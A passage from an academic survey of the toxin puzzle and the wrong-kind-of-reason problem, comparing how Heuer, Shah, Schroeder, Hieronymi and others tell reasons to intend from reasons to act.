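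Now suppose that Ellie would quite like to see the film, but not enough to make time for it. The prospect of calming Paul could then make her decide to go. Her intention would help him just as before, but now she can respond to that fact directly. Heuer concludes that a reason to intend can work this way only when you also have some reason to do what you intend.

She draws on John McDowell's idea that an intention for the future *becomes* the intention with which you act, if you keep track of time and don't forget or change your mind. She compares this to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. The intention to drink the toxin has no later intention to become, and if you are rational, you know at midnight that you won't intend to drink when the time comes.

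But having some reason to act can't be enough. If the toxin tasted delicious, you would have a reason to drink it, but you would still prefer not to be ill for a day and would expect not to drink it. Ellie's mild interest in the film helps because she has little to lose by going. It is also doubtful whether a reason to act is always necessary. Morauta has no reason to raise his arm, and if he can still intend to raise it for the money, Heuer's condition is too strict.

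Heuer and Persson disagree less than they seem to. Both think you can't respond to the prize directly by intending to drink the toxin, and Persson accepts that in everyday speech we can call the prize a reason to intend. But he thinks that, strictly speaking, it is a reason to want the intention, while Heuer thinks a reason to have an attitude is still a reason to have it even if you can't respond to it directly.

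### Do reasons to intend come from reasons to act?

The argument that you have no reason to intend to drink the toxin because you have no reason to drink it assumes that reasons to intend depend on reasons to act. Nishi Shah defended this assumption in *How Action Governs Intention* (2008). On his view, you settle whether to intend to do something by settling whether to do it, so only reasons to act are relevant, and the prize would have no bearing on whether to intend to drink. He says the two questions are connected this way because the concept of intention, as we use it in deliberation, includes a standard for forming intentions correctly.

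Heuer replies that people can violate standards and sometimes have good reasons to. Even if Shah's standard means you shouldn't intend to drink for the money, it doesn't follow that you can't. A million dollars might even be a reason to violate the standard.

Heuer also rejects a claim that both Shah and Schroeder accept, that reasons to act are normally reasons to intend. You have a reason not to go into space without a spacesuit, but you aren't irrational if you have never formed an intention about it. You may have a reason to do something spontaneously, but intending to be spontaneous would defeat the purpose. Heuer argues that it would be irrational to ignore an undefeated reason to intend if you were aware of it, and nobody in these cases is irrational. A defender could answer that reasons to intend only matter when the question of what to do comes up, but this would explain only the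 spacesuit case.

Persson's view is close to the opposite one, that reasons for attitudes come first. He thinks that we have reasons for acts only because attitudes control them, and that only attitudes can be conclusions of reasoning. Heuer objects to reducing reasons to act to reasons to intend, because some reasons to act are reasons to produce an outcome, whatever you intend. If you save someone's life without meaning to, you have still done what you had reason to do. Putting reasons for attitudes first doesn't make the prize a primary reason to intend either, since Persson thinks the attitude the prize directly supports is wanting to have the intention.

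Heuer thinks reasons to intend often come from the usefulness of intending. Carl is on a diet, and a friend has given him Belgian chocolates. If he doesn't think about it, he will finish them, so he has a reason to form the intention not to eat them. This reason is state-given, like the prize, because it comes from the value of having the intention. Carl has no trouble responding to it, though, because the intention is useful only insofar as it helps him do something he already has reason to do. The intention to drink the toxin, by contrast, would be useful even if you never drank it.

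## What makes a reason to intend the wrong kind

If Heuer is right about Carl and the chocolates, being state-given may not be enough to make a reason to intend the wrong kind. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. They devised some of these tests for admiration or desire and never applied them to the toxin case, so their implications for it are partly inferred.

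### Facts about drinking

The simplest test of whether a reason for an attitude is the right kind is whether it is object-given, meaning that it is a fact about the attitude's object rather than the attitude itself. The prize seems to fail this test because the billionaire pays for the intention, not for drinking. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that every property of an attitude has a matching property of its object. If desiring the saucer of mud would save you from the demon, then the mud is such that desiring it would save you from the demon. They don't extend this argument to the toxin case, but it extends easily. Drinking the toxin is such that intending to do it earns a million dollars, so the prize now looks like a fact about drinking.

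This seems to be only a fact about the intention, restated as a fact about its object, but we need a way to tell which of the two properties is basic. We can't decide by asking whether the attitude or its object is valuable, because that would make the fitting-attitude analysis circular. Mark LeBar suggested to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen that the right reasons must come from genuine properties, which have causal powers. The mud's property has none, since the desire for the mud is what would stop the demon. Drinking the toxin likewise does nothing to bring in the money.

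Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer with the example of a demon who demands that you admire *him* and will punish you if you don't. His readiness to punish you is a genuine property of the object of the attitude, but it is still the wrong kind of reason to admire him because it doesn't make him admirable.

They also consider counting only a thing's internal properties, which do not depend on its surroundings, as the right kind of reason to value it. This would exclude the demon's threat, but it would also exclude the fact that a dress belonged to Princess Diana, and they think people can value the dress for its own sake because of that fact. The proposal would not work for intentions, since most reasons to do something concern what doing it will bring about.

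The demon who wants admiration has no close counterpart in the toxin case, because an intention is about an act. The billionaire could pay people for intending to shake his hand, but shaking it would still earn them nothing. With intentions, we can ask whether a fact is a reason to do the intended act, and the prize is not a reason to drink. *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, by Schroeder, shows that the test needs a refinement like this. If what you intend is *that you go to the beach*, then evidence that you will go bears on the object of your intention, but it isn't a reason to intend to go. Ted's excellent evidence that he will drink the toxin likewise doesn't count in favour of drinking it.

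### What you admire someone for

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen then propose that a right reason has a dual role. It justifies the attitude and is also the feature on account of which you hold it. A person's courage is a reason to admire her, and it is what you admire her for. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, has a reason to care about her friend for his own sake, because doing so will make her happier. But she should care about him for his kindness or his humour, because caring about him for the sake of her own happiness wouldn't make her happier.

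Beliefs need slightly different treatment, because the belief that it is raining doesn't usually include any grounds for thinking so. For beliefs, the second role of a right reason is to be a premise. You can infer that it is raining from the fact that your cat has come in wet, but you can't infer that your problem has a solution from the fact that believing this would make your life more bearable.

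Intentions seem to be like beliefs in this respect. You can reason to drinking something from the fact that it will cure your headache, but not from the fact that *intending* to drink the toxin pays a million dollars, because you know the money doesn't depend on whether you drink. So the prize would lack the second role and count as the wrong kind of reason.

Folke Tersman found a counterexample to the dual-role test. Suppose the demon demands that you admire him precisely for his determination to punish you if you don't. His determination both justifies your admiration and is what you admire him for, so it passes the test, even though it is despicable. Stephen Darwall doubted that anyone could admire a person for this reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are less skeptical, because some people may feel a masochistic admiration for their tormentors, and they think the example would be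 a problem even if it were merely conceivable.

In a matching toxin case, a billionaire would pay you for having an intention to drink the toxin that you formed because intending to drink it pays. It is hard to see how anyone could form that intention. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think no sane person could desire the mud for its own sake on account of the benefits of desiring it, and the new toxin case looks similar. Tersman's example may therefore be a weaker objection to the test when we apply it to intentions.

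Justin D'Arms suggested a repair. Each attitude has a characteristic concern. Shame is about weaknesses, amusement is about incongruities, and admiration is about strengths or achievements. A reason is of the right kind only if it justifies the attitude *because* it is the sort of feature the attitude is concerned with. To admire the demon for his determination, you have to see it as a strength. But your admiration is justified because you don't want to be punished.

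Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen have two worries about the repair. Calling something a strength may already be a way of calling it good, in which case the analysis would explain one value in terms of another. They also doubt that desire and preference have characteristic concerns. Without such concerns, Tersman's demon can simply demand that we desire something. Intention may be easier to handle than desire. If intention's characteristic concern is what to do, the prize fails D'Arms's condition, because it has no bearing on what to do tomorrow afternoon.

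They end without a solution. Defenders could restrict the analysis to emotions such as admiration, but then they could not explain what it is to be desirable. They could treat fittingness as basic, but it would be at least as puzzling as value. Explaining it as a match between an attitude and the value of its object would be circular.

### Settling a question

Hieronymi thinks the problem comes from defining a reason as something that counts in favour of an action or attitude. She agrees with Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen that, on this definition, the benefits of an attitude are reasons to have it. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, she proposes instead that a reason is "a consideration that bears on a question".

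You form some attitudes just by settling a question. If you settle that the butler did it, you thereby believe it. If you settle whether to go to the movies by deciding to go, you thereby intend to go. Hieronymi calls a reason for such an attitude *constitutive* if it bears on the question you settle in forming that attitude, and these reasons are the right kind. Reasons that show only that the attitude would be good to have are *extrinsic*, and these are the wrong kind.

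The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he did it. If you find this and the other evidence convincing, you already believe that he is guilty and have nothing further to do. The mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he is guilty. You can be convinced that believing it would save your life and still think he is innocent. You may then wish that you believed it, or look for a way to make yourself believe it. So an extrinsic reason for one attitude is a constitutive reason for a second attitude about the first.

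The same fact can be both a constitutive and an extrinsic reason for a belief. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) imagines that it is Friday and she has an exam on Wednesday. This is a constitutive reason to believe she will do well, since she has plenty of time to study. It is also an extrinsic reason to believe it, since she wants to enjoy the weekend and won't if she is worrying. She also argues there that we can no more intend at will than believe at will.

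To intend to drink the toxin, you have to settle whether to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The day of illness bears on that question, while the million dollars bears on whether it would be good to intend to drink. If you find the money a convincing reason, you will conclude that you would love to have the intention, but you still won't have it. Rudy-Hiller attributes an explanation of this sort to Hieronymi and Shah, but doubts that it solves the puzzle.

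### The glass of water

The two questions can overlap, so Hieronymi doesn't define the wrong kind of reason as a state-given one. If you complain that she has no intention of coming to your party, your complaint is about her intentions, but it can also be a reason for her to come.

In her more elaborate example, an experimenter with a reliable intention detector wants to see whether intentions to do different things produce different patterns. The experimenter asks you to intend to drink a glass of water. You know to drink the water, and your reason is that deciding to drink it will produce the intention the experimenter wants. The value of having the intention therefore bears on whether to drink.

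In the same footnote of *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi says she would argue that the value of the intention doesn't bear on whether to act in the toxin case, but she doesn't give the argument. The reason is probably that drinking the toxin would make you ill, and you would have to drink it long after the intention had stopped earning you anything. In the laboratory, you can decide to drink and then drink immediately, and neither does you any harm.

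But drinking the water doesn't help the experimenter either, because the detector will have registered your intention before you drink. If her request is still a reason to drink, this seems to be because deciding to drink is the natural way to produce the intention and drinking is harmless. By the same argument, Morauta's million would be a reason for him to raise his arm, which he denies. To decide who is right, we would need to know when a consideration bears on a question.

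Hieronymi doesn't try to say when a consideration bears on a question. Her test also counts considerations that a person *takes* to bear on the question, even mistakenly, so a reason of the right kind may be a bad one. In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, Hieronymi (2013) gives the example of believing that things will go well today. Your being a Capricorn is a bad reason of the right kind to believe this, while the fact that believing it would make you feel better is a pretty good reason of the wrong kind. Similarly, the billionaire's prize is a good reason of the wrong kind to intend to drink the toxin, but it would become a bad reason of the right kind if a hypnotist convinced you that the billionaire pays only people who drink.

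This is also why she doesn't claim to rescue the fitting-attitude analysis. Even if we knew which questions people settle when they admire someone, we wouldn't know how they ought to settle them. A defender of the analysis would still have to exclude bad reasons of the right kind.

In *Reasons Wrong and Right*, Sharadin (2016) objects that attitudes such as fear and admiration may not be answers to any question. You can settle any number of questions about how dangerous something is without being afraid of it, and you can judge that someone is generous without admiring her. Yet her generosity is clearly the right kind of reason to admire her, and a bribe is clearly the wrong kind. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi had argued that we can ask people for their reasons for admiring someone, and that this suggests admiration involves an answer to some question. That doesn't seem to follow,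 because people can have reasons for a feeling without the feeling being an answer. The objection doesn't affect intention, which is one of Hieronymi's two clearest cases. But if Sharadin is right, her explanation of the toxin case won't also explain the demon case.

### Reasons not to decide yet

*The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* challenges the object-given test with examples of reasons *against* having an attitude. Schroeder first lists four marks that distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind. Attitudes are easier to form for reasons of the right kind. Only these reasons make an attitude more rational as an attitude of its type or bear on whether it is correct. Finally, reasons of the wrong kind share a recognizable flavour. He applies these marks to the toxin puzzle and finds that the prize is the wrong kind of reason, though he leaves correctness aside because philosophers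 disagree about what makes an intention correct.

In his main example, he is deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The traffic will be bad, and the trip is worth it only if his brother is there. His brother will call this afternoon to tell him. The call is a good reason not to decide yet, and waiting for it is easy and rational. But it is not a reason to go or to stay at home. The reason not to decide yet concerns the benefits of not having made up his mind, so it seems to be state-given, but it has the marks of the right kind of reason.

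Schroeder gives a similar example about belief. His doctor has sent a suspicious spot from his skin to a lab. Earlier spots were benign, so this one probably is too. The fact that the lab will soon report is a reason not to conclude yet that the spot is benign, even though it isn't evidence either way.

He contrasts these cases with one in which he is due to give a talk at Oxford and is offered a thousand dollars not to decide whether to wear clothes to it until half an hour beforehand. He would find it hard to stay undecided just for the money. This case is much more like the toxin case, so there seem to be right and wrong kinds of state-given reasons.

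A defender of the object-given test might defend only the weaker claim that reasons *to* intend to do something are always reasons to do it. Schroeder points out that this is all the toxin case supports. To challenge it, he supposes that his wife needs to know now whether she will have the car tomorrow. This could make it rational for him to decide now to stay at home. But it isn't a reason to stay at home, because she will be fine with or without the car as long as she can plan ahead.

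Suppose instead that someone offers him a thousand dollars to decide before his brother calls. He is 80 percent confident that his brother will be in Los Angeles, which isn't quite enough to justify the drive. If he decides now, he should decide to stay at home, but he will probably have to change his mind this afternoon. Schroeder says the same sort of situation makes it hard to intend to drink the toxin. His wife's request doesn't have this problem, because once she has made plans that rely on his decision, he will have a reason to stick to it.

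Schroeder suggests that the right kind of reasons are connected with what an attitude is for. Intentions close off deliberation and help us coordinate, which is why his wife's plans and his brother's call matter. The billionaire would pay you even if your intention never led to anything. On this view, Carl's reason to resolve not to eat the chocolates is the right kind, because the resolution helps him only by doing what intentions normally do. Schroeder doesn't offer this as a complete theory, and he notices a difficulty. If someone paid him not to have an intention *that plays its normal role*, the payment would be connected with that role but would still look like the wrong kind of reason.

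### Getting the decision made

Schroeder's objection also applies to Hieronymi's test, as he notes. His wife's need to plan doesn't bear on whether to drive, so Hieronymi's test classifies that need as the wrong kind of reason to intend to stay at home.

Hieronymi accepts this result. Schroeder's principle is that if something quacks like a duck, it's a duck, and she replies that a robot at Disneyland could quack like a duck too. She thinks marks like his are useful for starting an inquiry, but that a good theory can show that some things with the marks belong in a different category.

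She also explains why the wife's need looks like the right kind of reason. Deciding *whether to drive* is different from deciding *to get that decision made*. The wife's need is an excellent reason to get the decision made, just as a stuffy room is a reason to open a window. But he has to base the decision itself on the traffic and his chances of seeing his brother. The two kinds of deciding do seem different, since people sometimes decide to get a decision made and then find that they can't make it.

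Schroeder anticipated this kind of reply and objected that the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reason would reappear among reasons for making up one's mind, since money and a coming phone call still seem different. Hieronymi answers that getting a decision made is an action, and that there is no such distinction among reasons for action. Money is therefore a perfectly good reason to get a decision made. The phone call works differently, because someone waiting for the call expects that he may change his mind, and so can't yet settle on a definite plan.

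This explains the Los Angeles case well, but it is less clear that it works for the spot on his skin. Waiting for a test result doesn't have to make you expect to change your mind, especially if all the earlier results were benign. Hieronymi leaves out the examples about belief to simplify her discussion, so she doesn't answer this part of Schroeder's objection.

Hieronymi notes that being paid to decide early about Los Angeles "differs importantly" from the toxin puzzle, though she doesn't say how. One difference is that you are paid for deciding early whichever way you decide, whereas the billionaire pays only if you intend to drink the toxin. You could get yourself to decide at midnight whether to drink it, but you would decide not to.

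Ted's case is as awkward for Hieronymi as for Persson. She holds that any reason for which someone settles a question is one they take to bear on it. So if Ted decides to drink the toxin for the million dollars, the money is the right kind of reason for him, though not for you.
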